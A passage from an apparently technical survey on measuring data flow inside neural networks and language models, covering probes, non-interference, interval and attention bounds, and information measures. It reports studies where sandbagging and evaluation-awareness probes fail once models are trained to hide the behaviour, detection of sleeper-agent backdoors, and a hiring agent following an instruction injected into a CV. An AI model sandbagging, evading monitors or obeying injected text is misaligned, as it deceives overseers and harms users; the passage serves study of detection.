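where R is the representation, B is a baseline such as position or surface text, and V is the family of probes that the researcher allows. The more obvious measure, Perf(R) - Perf(B), penalises a representation for leaving out what the baseline already has. In Hewitt's example, a baseline that ignores context tags three words out of four correctly, and fails on a word used in its less common role. The representation encodes a tag only for such unusual cases, so it gets one word in four right. The obvious measure gives 25% - 75% = -50%. With both inputs the probe gets everything right, so the conditional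 measure is 100% - 75% = 25%, which is the representation's real contribution.

For this method, Hewitt counts only the information that the chosen family of probes can extract. Later layers cannot contain more information than the input, but computation can increase the amount that probes can extract. He imagines a box that replaces each hard logic puzzle with a unique number. The number identifies the puzzle and so determines its solution, but it makes the solution no easier to find. If the box instead printed the solution in an unfamiliar code, it would have done nearly all the work of solving the puzzle.

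A conditional gain depends on both the baseline and the family of probes. A gain over one list of text features may disappear when the baseline uses a better list.

### Probes that depend on the wording

Probes that monitor a model's conduct can rely heavily on surface text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy and bias. The surrounding text often reveals these behaviours, for example when a system prompt tells the model to answer wrongly or the model writes in its reasoning that it will. Filtering out such text lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

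The researchers then trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. AUROC for bias fell from 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation to 0.58 on these models, and AUROC for sandbagging fell from 0.89 to 0.51, which is close to chance. The new models differ from the old ones in more than their wording, so the extra training may account for some of the drop, but the filtering results point in the same direction.

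*The Illusion of Intent* reports a more extreme collapse in probes for malicious intent, from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 after the most predictive words were removed. A score that far below 0.5 means the ranking has reversed, so the edited prompts must still contain a strong cue that points the wrong way. Format can have a similar effect. According to *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, probes that seemed to detect whether a model knows it is being tested responded mostly to the structured layout of benchmark prompts and failed on free-form ones.

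None of these studies concerns data flow, and the analogy is imperfect. Sandbagging is a fact about the model, whether or not the text mentions it. A data-flow edge between two lines of a program follows from the text itself, so removing all textual evidence of the edge would remove the edge. The useful test of whether a model represents a dependence is to change the wording, keep the dependence, and check whether the probe still detects it.

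### Present but unused

A property may play no part in the output even if the network itself computed it. Network A shows why this is hard to test. It holds two copies of s, which cancel in its output p + s - s.

The classic way to test for use is to remove what the probe found and see what changes. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a trained probe to steer a model in 2018. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues removed information by repeatedly fitting a probe and deleting the direction it had found. A year later, Elazar and colleagues measured how such removal changed a model's behaviour, in a test known as amnesic probing. For a probe with direction w, the removal step is

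$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w .$$

In network A, the result depends on which probe the fitting produces. A probe that uses only the second unit has w = (0, 1, 0), and one that uses both copies equally has w = (0, 1, 1). Both recover s without error.

| p | s | Hidden layer | Output | Output after removing (0, 1, 0) | Output after removing (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
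| 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | -1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing the direction (0, 1, 0) deletes one copy of s and leaves the other with nothing to cancel it, so the output changes whenever s is 1. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the network uses s. Removing (0, 1, 1) deletes both copies, so the output stays the same and the researcher correctly concludes that the network doesn't use s. Repeating the removal until no probe can find s leads to the same correct conclusion in this network, but in a larger one each round risks deleting something else. Barez and colleagues warn about such side effects. They also warn that a network may have used the information even if its behaviour doesn't change after a removal, because another copy or another route may have taken over.

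In trained networks, probes and removal tests often disagree. *Much Easier Said Than Done* examined four image classifiers, including AlexNet and VGG16. Linear probes picked out highly selective units as the most important, but removing those units reduced performance only slightly, and only in some cases. The units that probes picked out were only weakly related to those whose removal hurt performance. Selectivity combined with a unit's average activity predicted the damage better, so the paper suggests that probes work as well as they do because their choices partly overlap with the units that matter.

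Liang and colleagues compared what probes could recover from language models with the models' own answers. They gave each of their eight models 2,000 pairs of shapes and prompted it to complete a line naming the constraint between the two shapes. Of the eight possible labels, they counted the one with the most probable first token as the model's answer. The models' macro-F1 ranged from 0.028 to 0.344, while linear probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725 on the same pairs. Mistral-7B's answer was "coincident" for 99.8% of the pairs. Correcting for each model's preference for particular labels raised the range to between 0.142 and 0.380. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-3B's score only from 0.089 to 0.138.

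The comparison was uneven because the probes were trained on thousands of labelled pairs, while the models were given at most a few. Liang and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the models on 400 labelled pairs using LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. The fine-tuned models scored between 0.637 and 0.699, slightly better than probes fitted to the same 400 pairs (0.611 to 0.627). Decision trees given only the raw numbers scored at most 0.484. Since the gap between probes and models closed with equal supervision, much of it may have reflected the models' unfamiliarity with the task. But fine-tuning can also create new representations, so this doesn't prove that the original models already represented the answer and lacked only a way to output it.

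Liang and colleagues also added noise to the tokens of one shape, kept the cases in which this changed the probe's prediction, and restored the clean activations one layer at a time. Restoring them at layer 4 recovered the original prediction in 75% to 84% of cases. Because this experiment measured the probe's prediction rather than the model's answer, it shows only that early activations feed the later ones that the probe reads. In another experiment, they measured the model's answer after pushing the activations along the average difference between "no constraint" and "parallel". At the strongest setting, the answer switched to "parallel" in at most 7% of cases, and random pushes did about as well. Pushing along a single average direction is a crude intervention, so its failure leaves open whether the models use the relation in a more complicated form.

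Hewitt replies that information can matter even if the network being probed doesn't use it. Engineers adapt networks to new tasks and build their middle layers into other systems, where easily extracted information can be useful even if it didn't affect the original output. A trace may also be enough to raise an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models with a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour. A single direction, computed from a few pairs of prompts such as a "yes" and a "no" to "Are you doing something dangerous?", identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. These are good reasons to probe for represented dependences, but such probing doesn't help an auditor who needs to know what reached a particular model's output.

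### What the controls and interventions answer

The objections so far call for better experiments, which many probing studies now run, but each experiment tests something narrower than whether A flows to B. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a retrieved document influenced a model's one-word verdict. The auditor has a probe that can tell from the final activations which of two documents the model received. If the probe does better than on an untrained network, training made the documents easier to tell apart. A low score on a control task rules out one kind of memorising, and a conditional gain shows that the activations contain something useful that the chosen baseline lacks. All three results are possible even if the document had no effect on the verdict.

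A removal test comes closer to detecting the flow because it measures the effect on the verdict. If the verdict changes, it depends on the direction that the auditor deleted, but that direction may also carry information from the user's question, and network A shows that a partial deletion can create a dependence that wasn't there before. Patching has a similar weakness, since copying one of network A's two s units from another run changes the output, but copying both does not. Internal interventions show what the output would be if certain activations had different values, but not whether any change to the document could produce those values.

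In the most direct experiment, which needs no probe, the auditor changes the document, keeps everything else fixed and compares the verdicts. Dubey and colleagues did something similar when they shuffled the foreign keys. If the model is deterministic, one changed verdict proves that there is a flow, but the auditor can rule one out with this experiment only by trying every possible document. That is feasible for Network A, which has only four possible inputs, but not for a document of 100 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, which has 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible versions.

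## The case for analysing the computation instead

Nobody can test a network on 50,000¹⁰⁰ documents, but analysts can learn something about all of them without running it on each one. They can use algebra to show, for example, that network A's output, p + s - s, equals p whatever s is. On the third view, auditors should establish flow this way, from the network's weights and operations.

### Non-interference

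Wurm takes the strictest definition of an absence of flow, non-interference, from Goguen and Meseguer, who introduced it to computer security in 1982. The analyst divides the inputs of a network N into a public part P and a secret part. The network has the property if

$$\forall x, x':\quad x_P = x'_P \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) = N(x'),$$

so that two inputs with the same public part always give the same output. "Secret" is only a label here. An auditor who worries about an untrusted document would treat the document as the secret part and the rest of the prompt as the public part.

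Network A has this property when p is public and s is secret. Network B, which masks s with a random bit r, lacks it when r is public, because flipping s always flips the output. In both cases, a probe's score supported the wrong conclusion.

To check the property in general, Wurm makes two copies of the network that share their public inputs but have separate secret inputs:

$$N_1(x_P, x_S, x'_S) = N(x_P, x_S), \qquad N_2(x_P, x_S, x'_S) = N(x_P, x'_S).$$

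The original network satisfies non-interference exactly when the two copies compute the same function. For network A, the copies compute p + s - s and p + s' - s', which both equal p. For network B, they compute s and s', which can differ. Building the copies takes time proportional to the size of the network, so any tool that can decide whether two networks are equivalent can also decide non-interference.

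Ruling out a hidden flow is hard because deciding equivalence is hard. For ReLU networks, both problems are co-NP-complete. Two inputs that agree on the public part but give different outputs are enough to prove that a flow exists, but there is no known general way to write a short proof that none exists.

Wurm shows how hard the problem is by turning logical formulas into networks. Each formula has m clauses, such as "a or b or not c", that must all hold at once. A small ReLU network can read the truth values as inputs and count the clauses they satisfy. Subtracting m - 1 and applying a ReLU leaves 1 if every clause holds and 0 otherwise. (Inputs other than 0 and 1 don't affect the result, because they never give a higher count than the 0s and 1s they round to.) If every input is secret, non-interference means the output never changes. The output is always 0 if no assignment satisfies the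 formula, and it varies if some assignment does. A fast checker for non-interference would therefore give a fast way to decide whether a formula of this kind can be satisfied, and most computer scientists believe no fast way exists.

This is a worst-case result, and a particular network may be easy to check, as network A is. For some other activation functions, including the usual sigmoids, Wurm places the problem in a class at least as hard. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can also plant a backdoor that no efficient detector can find.

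Wurm also calls exact non-interference the wrong specification for a trained model. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the trained network will almost certainly depend on it a little, and even a difference in the ninth decimal place violates the definition, just as a reversed verdict would. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) reject it as a target for language-model agents for a similar reason. Any token may weakly affect any later one, so an analysis that requires zero flow either flags nearly everything or takes too long to compute.

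According to Wurm, practitioners want a guarantee that the output does not depend appreciably on the secret. He formalises this by comparing two populations of inputs, such as those with and without a protected attribute. For every input in one population, some input in the other must give an output within distance δ of the first input's output, and vice versa. The condition has a "for every" followed by a "some", which puts it one level higher in the standard hierarchy of hard problems. Wurm conjectures that it is as hard as any problem at that level.

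But this condition can miss a flow. Suppose a network outputs s XOR r, and compare the inputs where s is 0 with those where s is 1. Both groups produce the outputs 0 and 1, so the distance between their outputs is zero, yet flipping s while holding r fixed always flips the output. An alternative would keep the original definition and require only that N(x) and N(x') differ by at most δ. That condition uses only "for every" quantifiers, so by Wurm's general lemma it stays in co-NP for ReLU networks. Someone must still choose δ, and checking the condition is still hard in the worst case.

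### Interval analysis and false flows

An analysis can avoid the cost of an exact answer by accepting some false alarms. Interval analysis replaces each number in a network with a range that must contain it, then passes the ranges through the layers. Suppose that p is 1 in network A and that s can be anything from 0 to 1. The output range is

$$1 + [0,1] - [0,1] = [0,2],$$

although the output is always 1. This calculation is sound, because the true output lies inside the range. But if the analyst takes the width of the range as evidence of flow, the result is a dependence on s that doesn't exist.

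Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the simplest example, a network that adds x to -x. When x is between 0 and 1, interval analysis returns [-1,1], although the sum is always 0. An interval stores only a lowest and a highest value, so the analysis treats the two operands as unrelated and includes the impossible case where one copy of x is 0 and the other is 1. Path tracing wrongly reports a flow in network A because it makes a cruder version of the same mistake.

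*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) calls this the dependency problem and illustrates it with a toy network for avoiding collisions. Two hidden units compute 2x + 3y and x + y from the distance x and the angle y of an approaching aircraft, and the output, a steering angle, is their difference. With x between 4 and 6 and y between 1 and 5, plain intervals give an output from 0 to 22, which is too wide to prove that it stays below 20. Wang and colleagues keep the formulas for as long as they can, subtract them to get x + 2y, and find the true range of 6 to 16.

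They also split the input range and analyse each part separately. In network A, halving the range of s narrows the output from [0,2] to [0.5,1.5], and each further halving brings it closer to 1. Splitting can therefore prove that s has very little effect, but not that it has none.

Zonotopes solve the problem for network A by keeping track of where each value came from. If s is written as 0.5 + 0.5ε, where ε can be anything from -1 to 1, both copies contain the same ε and the subtraction removes it:

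$$1 + (0.5 + 0.5\varepsilon) - (0.5 + 0.5\varepsilon) = 1.$$

This is exact only while the operations are linear. Suppose s ranges from -1 to 1 and each copy passes through its own ReLU. The method Albarghouthi describes approximates each ReLU's output by 0.25 + 0.5ε plus a new error term of up to 0.25 in either direction. The two copies still cancel in reality, but their error terms do not cancel in the analysis, so the difference appears to range from -0.5 to 0.5. This again indicates a false flow, with half the width that plain intervals would give.

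Analyses of this kind now run on fairly large networks. One of them, DeepPoly, relates neurons to one another through linear bounds. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) completed a DeepPoly analysis of an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons. The largest network that any earlier implementation completed in their tests had about 968,000. Even a completed analysis may not prove the property in question, because the bounds can be too loose.

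### How attention bounds a small change

For transformers, Xu and colleagues ask a narrower question that has a cleaner answer. They start from the model's computation on one recorded prompt and output, and ask how the output changes when a span of the input changes by a vanishingly small amount. This is called the span's first-order effect.

Consider a single attention head that gathers information at position t from an earlier position i. The head computes a value and a key at position i from the normalized hidden state ĥ, as v = W_V ĥ and k = W_K ĥ. A small change at i can affect the head's output in two ways. It can change the value that the head copies, or it can change the key and so shift how much attention position i receives. The derivative contains a term for each:

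$$\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial \hat h_i} = a_{ti}\, W_O\left[\,W_V + \frac{(v_i - \bar o_t)\, q_t^\top W_K}{\sqrt d}\,\right],$$

where ō is the weighted average of the values before W_O acts on it. Both terms have the attention weight a as a factor.

In the earlier example, two positions have attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If their values are the single numbers 1 and 3, the weighted average is about 1.24. Raising the second value by a small amount δ raises the average by 0.12δ. Raising the second position's scaled comparison by δ raises the average by 0.12 × (3 - 1.24)δ, or about 0.21δ. If the second weight were zero, neither change would affect the average.

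The size of the derivative is therefore at most a × c, where c depends on the sizes of the weight matrices, the query and the values. To extend this bound to many layers, Xu and colleagues give each position a number θ that limits how strongly it can respond to the span. Before the first layer, θ is 1 inside the span and 0 everywhere else. Each layer then updates it:

$$\theta_j^{\text{new}} = \Lambda_j\,\theta_j + \rho_j \sum_{i<j} g_{ji}\,\theta_i, \qquad g_{ji} = \sum_{\text{heads}} a_{ji}\,c_{ji}.$$

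The first term carries forward what position j already has, and Λ limits how much the layer can amplify it. The second term adds what position j receives from earlier positions through attention, and ρ limits the amplification that follows.

Suppose that the span is position 1 and that Λ, ρ and c are all 1. In the first layer, position 2 attends to position 1 with a weight of 0.5, so position 2's θ becomes 0.5. In the second layer, position 3 attends to position 2 with a weight of 0.5, so position 3's θ becomes 0.25, even though it never attended to position 1. If the two steps happened in the opposite order, position 3 would attend to position 2 before position 2 had received anything from position 1, and position 3's θ would stay at 0.

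Xu and colleagues prove by induction that θ is always at least as large as the true first-order effect. It follows that a span has no first-order effect on a position if no chain of attention leads from the span to that position.

On its own, the theorem rules out very little. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so every earlier token has a route to every later position unless the architecture blocks it. Some models block attention beyond a fixed window, but information can still cross the gap in several steps. The numerical bound may also be very loose. If Λ were 2 at each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, the carried-forward term alone would grow by a factor of about 69 billion. Xu and colleagues use the theorem to decide which signals to measure, not to conclude from the value of θ that an input has no effect.

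The theorem doesn't cover hybrid models with state-space layers. These layers keep a running memory, and each token writes to it and controls how quickly older contents fade. A token can therefore change the output by erasing older contents, even if nothing later uses what the token wrote. Attention weights would not show this erasure.

### Measuring flow in bits

Štorek and colleagues define flow as the mutual information I(U; Y) between random Gaussian noise U, added to the vectors that represent a span of the prompt, and the model's next token Y. The noise has variance τ in every direction. The mutual information measures how much the token reveals about the noise, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent.

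In the running example, an agent screens an applicant with two years of JavaScript experience for a job that requires five years of Python and machine learning. The CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent follows it. The estimated flow into the recommendation was 82 bits from the injected instruction, 27 bits from the system prompt with the hiring criteria, and 16 bits from the rest of the text.

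The exact mutual information is too expensive to compute, because it requires averaging the model's output over all possible noise. Štorek and colleagues replace the model near the recorded prompt with a simpler channel that multiplies the noise by a matrix and adds fresh Gaussian noise. The information that this channel carries has a formula:

$$\mathrm{GIF}(\tau) = \tfrac12 \log\det(I + \tau M), \qquad M = J^\top W^\top\!\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right) W J .$$

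Here J describes how the final hidden state responds to the span, W turns that state into scores for the possible next tokens, and p contains the resulting probabilities. The middle factor, the Fisher information, converts changes in the scores into changes in the distribution that an observer could detect.

They then prove that the measure is locally sound:

$$I(U;Y) \le \mathrm{GIF}(\tau) + o(\tau) \quad \text{as } \tau \to 0,$$

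where the last term shrinks faster than τ does. The true flow is the average divergence between the token distribution for a particular noise value and the distribution averaged over all noise. Replacing the averaged distribution with the unperturbed one can only increase this number. For small noise, the increased number is close to τ/2 times the trace of M (the sum of its diagonal entries), and the difference between that and the formula above is of order τ².

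The same quantity connects the measure to attention. Xu and colleagues show that a constant times τθ² bounds the local flow, again apart from a term that vanishes faster than τ. If no attention route leads from the span to the output, θ and the local flow are both zero.

"Local" is an important restriction. The proof doesn't specify how small τ must be for the last term to be negligible, and the noisy vectors usually correspond to no actual words. An attacker who rewrites a document replaces whole words, which can move the vectors much further.

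Štorek and colleagues estimate the trace from a few random directions, because computing M in full would take one backward pass through the model for each dimension of the hidden state, or 5,376 passes for the widest model they tested. The bound then holds only with some probability, and only after they enlarge the estimate to allow for error. By their formula, estimating the trace to within 50% with 95% probability takes 38 products with M.

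### Where each signal fails

The bounds so far show only that a small signal implies a small local effect. Xu and colleagues prove that a signal can be large when there is no flow and tiny when there is one.

Because one head can cancel another, as the two copies of s do in network A, no amount of attention guarantees even a slight first-order effect. Xu and colleagues extend this to comparisons between two inputs. One head gives the first input a weight of 0.6 and the second a weight of 0.4. Another head attends only to the first input and writes -0.6 times what the first head would write for that input at a weight of 1. The first input's contributions sum to 0.6 - 0.6 = 0, while the second input contributes 0.4. Both heads attend more to the first input, but only the second affects the output, so a rule that treats more attention as more evidence of flow ranks the two inputs in the wrong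 order.

The opposite failure occurs when an input controls how much attention it receives. Suppose a head attends to a placeholder with score 20u and a neutral position with score 0, and the two positions favour different output tokens. At the recorded value u = -1, the placeholder receives a weight of about 2.1 × 10⁻⁹. If u were 1, it would receive almost all the attention and the output would switch. The placeholder therefore determines the output at both values, even though it receives almost no attention at u = -1. Xu and colleagues compare this to a branch that a program does not take. They found no true flow in their data with attention this faint in every head, so this case may be rare in practice.

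Gradients and Fisher information fail when the model is confident. Suppose that the scores of two possible tokens are 20u and 0, and that the recorded u is 1. The model chooses the first token with near certainty, and nudging u hardly changes the probability. The gradient of the log-probability is 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ and the Fisher information is 8.2 × 10⁻⁷. Setting u to -1 would nevertheless reverse the choice. In general, if p is the probability of the token that the model produced,

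$$\lVert \nabla_u \log p \rVert \le \sqrt2\,(1-p)\,\lVert J_z \rVert,$$

where J_z describes how the scores respond to the input. The bound goes to zero as p approaches 1, unless J_z grows fast enough to compensate. Attention weights have no such factor, because the model computes them before it turns its final state into probabilities.

This does not contradict the soundness theorem for GIF. The output carries almost no information about small noise around u = 1, so the small number is right by GIF's definition of flow. It is misleading only for an auditor who wants to know whether a different input would have changed the answer. For example, the measure can miss the influence of a document that settles a one-word verdict beyond doubt.

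Removing an input and observing what changes avoids the confidence problem, but it fails when the same content appears twice. Suppose a refund policy appears in both a retrieved document and the prompt template, and the model's answer depends only on whether at least one copy is present. Removing either copy alone has no effect, but removing both changes the answer. An exact analysis would not help, because non-interference holds for each copy when the other stays in place. The auditor has to treat the two copies as one input, which requires noticing that they have the same content.

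Xu and colleagues have another reason to count both copies. Under their definition, content "reaches" the output if the output visibly reflects it, and an answer based on the policy reflects the content of both. So three definitions of flow are in use: dependence across all possible inputs, information about small noise, and visible use in one recorded call. An input can satisfy one definition and fail another, and some disagreements over methods are about which kind of flow to measure.

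### Calibration and machine-checked proofs

Neither strong nor faint attention establishes whether data flowed, so Xu and colleagues fit a readout to attention weights from labelled calls. To handle cancellations such as the one above, the readout must be able to lower its score when some heads attend more strongly. It can therefore reverse the ranking the theorem suggests, so the theorem no longer guarantees its decisions.

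A threshold calibrated on labelled calls can replace the lost guarantee with a statistical one. Suppose an auditor is willing to miss 1% of true flows and has labelled calls from 999 groups of related software projects. The auditor picks one true flow at random from each group, ranks the 999 scores, and sets the threshold at the tenth lowest. A flow picked the same way from a new group then has at most a 10 in 1,000 chance of scoring below the threshold. This bound holds for any scoring method, but a poor one will prune few inputs. If 2% of true flows have gradients close to zero, a gradient-based threshold must also be close to zero, and almost every input will pass it.

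This guarantee holds only if the new project is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning it could just as well have been one of them. An attacker who designs a document to evade the readout violates that assumption. The 1% is also an average over projects, so the miss rate in any particular project can be much higher.

Xu and colleagues checked all their theorems in Lean 4, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. This exposed conditions that informal arguments can easily omit. For instance, one result about confident outputs holds only if a single token has the highest score. Štorek and colleagues also checked their mathematics in Lean, but note that this does not verify any deployed model.

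A checked proof rules out mistakes in the reasoning from the assumptions to the conclusion. It doesn't show that a deployed model satisfies those assumptions. For GIF, an analyst would have to establish the constants in the smoothness condition for the particular model and prompt. The proof also covers only the formula, not the software that evaluates it, which rounds numbers and, for GIF, uses an estimation method whose accuracy the Lean proof assumes. The counterexamples show that certain heads and models can exist, but it would take measurement to find out how often trained models contain anything like them.

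### Where the three views part

Some of the apparent conflict arises because the two sides are asking different questions. Non-interference is about a model's output, so it cannot refute a probe for dependences represented inside the model. Supporters of using probes to study internal flow can also accept that a decodable value may have no effect on the output.

The remaining disagreement over represented dependences is whether a simple readout can express the relation between two particular places, or only properties of each place by itself. Those who think it can express the relation take success on new cases, beyond what the controls explain, as evidence that the model has encoded the dependence. The others suspect that this success comes from a cue the controls left out.

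The views also lead to different predictions about changes that leave behaviour intact. A probe that has found the dependences in a program should still find them after someone renames the variables, but the score of a probe that relies on surface cues should fall. Changing a network's internal coordinates similarly tests a frozen readout, which may fail even though the network still computes the same function. Whether the network satisfies non-interference cannot change, because the definition refers only to inputs and outputs.

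For internal flow, the dispute is over what kind of error an auditor can accept. A sound analysis misses nothing within its assumptions but may flag nearly every input, while a fitted readout can rule out many inputs but will miss some flows. Xu and colleagues built a tool that falls between the two, choosing its inputs from theory and fitting its weights to labelled examples. It can therefore be compared directly with a probe of hidden states on the same calls and labels.

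## Whether a linear readout can express a relation between two places

A linear edge probe joins the hidden states of two places and computes one weighted sum over the pair. That sum splits into a part for each place, so the score for places i and j is

$$\mathrm{score}(i,j) = u\cdot h_i + v\cdot h_j + c .$$

Sun and Kazakov's probe has this form. No term in it depends on both states at once, which limits the relations it can express. We derive that limit ourselves below.

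### Four pairs from one program

Consider a program with two separate chains:

```
1   a = read()
2   b = read()
3   c = a + 1
4   d = b + 1
```

Line 3 depends on line 1, and line 4 depends on line 2. The crossed pairs, 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, are not dependences. The two true edges together involve each of the four states once, and so do the two crossed pairs. Their total scores must therefore be equal:

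$$\mathrm{score}(1,3)+\mathrm{score}(2,4) = \mathrm{score}(1,4)+\mathrm{score}(2,3).$$

Suppose that line 1 contributes 2 as a source, line 3 contributes 1 as a target, and lines 2 and 4 contribute 0.

| Pair | Dependence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | yes | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 2 and 4 | yes | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 1 and 4 | no | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| 2 and 3 | no | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Both totals are 3. One edge outscores both non-edges and the other outscores neither, so the AUROC is 2/4, or 0.5.

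Other weights give the same result, because the two edges' scores always have the same total as the two non-edges' scores. If an edge has the highest score, the other edge must have the lowest, so one edge outscores both non-edges and the other outscores neither. If a non-edge has the highest score, the other non-edge must have the lowest, so each edge outscores one non-edge. The edges therefore score higher in two of the four comparisons, with ties counted as half. In the example, a threshold of 2.5 classifies three of the four pairs correctly. No threshold can classify all four correctly, because both edges would have to score above it and both non-edges at or below it, and the totals would then differ.

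The difference between score(1,j) and score(2,j) is u · (h₁ - h₂), which doesn't involve j, so a probe that scores line 1 above line 2 as the source for line 3 must do the same for line 4. *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (2021) describes the same weakness in networks that process graphs, and calls it static attention. *Attentional Graph Neural Network Is All You Need* (2023) proves that passing the sum through an increasing function or a softmax doesn't help, because neither changes which candidate comes first.

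Giving the probe the difference between the two states doesn't help either, because a weighted difference is still a sum of one term from each state. When Sun and Kazakov added it, their probe's AUROC went from 0.869 to 0.870.

With more chains the limit is looser. If n sources each feed one target of their own, and the probe scores every source with every target, the highest possible AUROC is

$$\frac{2n-1}{3n},$$

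which is 0.5 for two chains, 0.56 for three and 0.63 for ten, and never reaches 2/3. To derive it, compare each edge with each non-edge. Comparisons in which the two share a line come in opposite pairs, and exactly one of each pair is right (or both are ties). The remaining comparisons come in threes whose score differences add up to zero, so at most two of the three can be right.

### Context in the hidden states

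A transformer's state at line 3 can contain much more than the text of line 3. Suppose it also stores the fact that line 3 takes its value from line 1. This may change v · h₃, but the change is the same whether the probe pairs line 3 with line 1 or with line 2. The equation holds for any four vectors, so it still holds with better training or more context, as long as the same four states make up all four pairs.

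A linear edge probe can still score well on a test that pools pairs from different programs, because states differ between programs. Suppose lines 3 and 4 of a second program only assign constants, so it has no edges, and a probe gives 1 to every pair whose later line uses a variable and 0 to every other pair. The probe can't tell which line feeds which in the first program, the only one with edges, because it gives all four pairs there a 1. But each edge scores the same as the two crossed pairs and higher than the second program's four pairs, so the AUROC over all eight pairs is 5/6, or 0.83. With nine programs like the second, it would be 0.97.

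Even within one program, an additive score can express some patterns perfectly. If one user lookup supplies every later call and nothing else supplies anything, the probe only has to recognise the lookup. When the probe scores every source with every target, the crossed pattern is the only structure it cannot express. Without that pattern, for any two sources, one feeds every target that the other feeds. The probe can then score each source by how many targets it feeds and set each target's threshold at the lowest score among its true sources. This still requires the scores to be linearly readable from the states.

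A linear probe can avoid the limit by predicting the name of the source from h_j, the state at line j. A researcher could fit separate weights w_k for each possible source k and compute w_k · h_j. If the state at line 3 encodes "line 1", this probe can recover it. But the sources must come from a fixed list, so a probe fitted for lines 1 to 10 has no weights for line 11.

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested whether a similar readout, a linear probe on the text's state alone, could predict the model's answer to a question about the text, such as which tense it is in. For tense, the probe's probabilities closely matched the model's in Llama-3.1-8B, with an average divergence of about 0.02, and matched less closely in Gemma-2-2B, at 0.23. Both probes predicted an answer from a short list, so neither had to match two places.

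A single state can also store several relations in a form that fixed linear probes can recover. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, work with a format that multiplies a vector for each content item (the filler) by a vector for its structural position (the role) and adds the products. Applied to the program above, with the source as filler and the target as role, the state would contain

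$$H = f_1 r_3^\top + f_2 r_4^\top .$$

To recover the source of line 3, a probe multiplies H by a vector u₃ chosen so that r₃ · u₃ = 1 and r₄ · u₃ = 0. The result is f₁, the vector for line 1. This operation is linear because u₃ is fixed.

Zhang and McCoy fitted encodings of this kind to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with subject, verb and object as roles. The encodings explained more than 60% of the variance in the final-token states of three large language models, and more than 90% in three models designed to produce sentence embeddings. Sentence roles are simpler than data flow, and all the sentences had the same structure. Still, the result makes it plausible that a later state could hold a relation that no linear probe could recover from the two original places.

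### XOR and network B

The four pairs have the same structure as XOR. Mark the lines that handle a with 0 and those that handle b with 1. A pair is an edge when its two marks agree and a non-edge when they differ, and XOR is 1 exactly when two bits differ. For any additive score f(x) + g(y),

$$f(0)+g(0)+f(1)+g(1) = f(0)+g(1)+f(1)+g(0).$$

A linear readout of two independent, evenly distributed bits therefore has an AUROC of 0.5 for their XOR and an accuracy of at most 75%. This is why a linear probe of network B's two hidden units, r and m, does no better than chance at recovering s, which is m XOR r. A single product would be enough to recover s:

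$$s = m + r - 2mr .$$

If the layer also had a unit holding the product mr, a linear probe could recover s perfectly. So how well a trained network can hide information in this way depends partly on whether it computes such products for other reasons.

Interpretability researchers have debated whether language models linearly represent the XOR of arbitrary pairs of features. One informal experiment gave LLaMA-2-13B true and false statements about the locations of cities. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". The XOR of these two features had no obvious use to the model, but linear probes at layer 14 recovered it almost perfectly. On a copy of the model with shuffled weights, the probes did not beat the 75% possible from the two features alone, so the architecture by itself doesn't explain the result. An attempt with a different model and pair of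 features reached only about 75%, which suggests that the effect is not universal.

A probe might recover the XOR of two features because the model computes many combinations early on, in case later layers need them. The XOR might also be a side effect of interference, if the presence of one feature slightly changes how the model encodes the other. In either case, the model need not use the XOR.

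If such combinations are common, they also make it harder to trust a probe outside the conditions it was fitted in. Suppose feature b is always 0 in the fitting data. The probe then cannot distinguish feature a from a XOR b, and may give weight to both. When b is 1, a XOR b is the opposite of a, so if the two signals were equally strong they would cancel, and the probe would be right only half the time. In the LLaMA experiment, the single features accounted for more of the variation in the activations than their XOR did, which may be why probes often transfer better than this argument suggests.

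For data flow, this could expose a secret masked within one state, as in network B. It would not help an edge probe on two separate states, because a product computed inside one state still contributes only to that state's term in the sum.

### Bilinear scores

A bilinear probe multiplies features of one state by features of the other:

$$\mathrm{score}(i,j) = h_i^\top B\, h_j .$$

Suppose the states of lines 1 and 3 are (1, 0), because both involve a, and the states of lines 2 and 4 are (0, 1), because both involve b. If B is the identity matrix, the score is 1 for each edge and 0 for each crossed pair, so the AUROC is 1. A different B can match features that the network stores in different directions, such as "assigns a" at line 1 and "uses a" at line 3. An invertible linear change of coordinates turns one bilinear probe into another, so bilinear probes are no more tied to particular units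 than linear probes are.

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), which studies relations between words, interprets such scores geometrically. Once the first state is fixed, Bᵀhᵢ is the weight vector of an ordinary linear classifier for the second. The orientation of the dividing plane can therefore change with the first state, whereas in a linear edge probe, changing the first state only shifts the plane.

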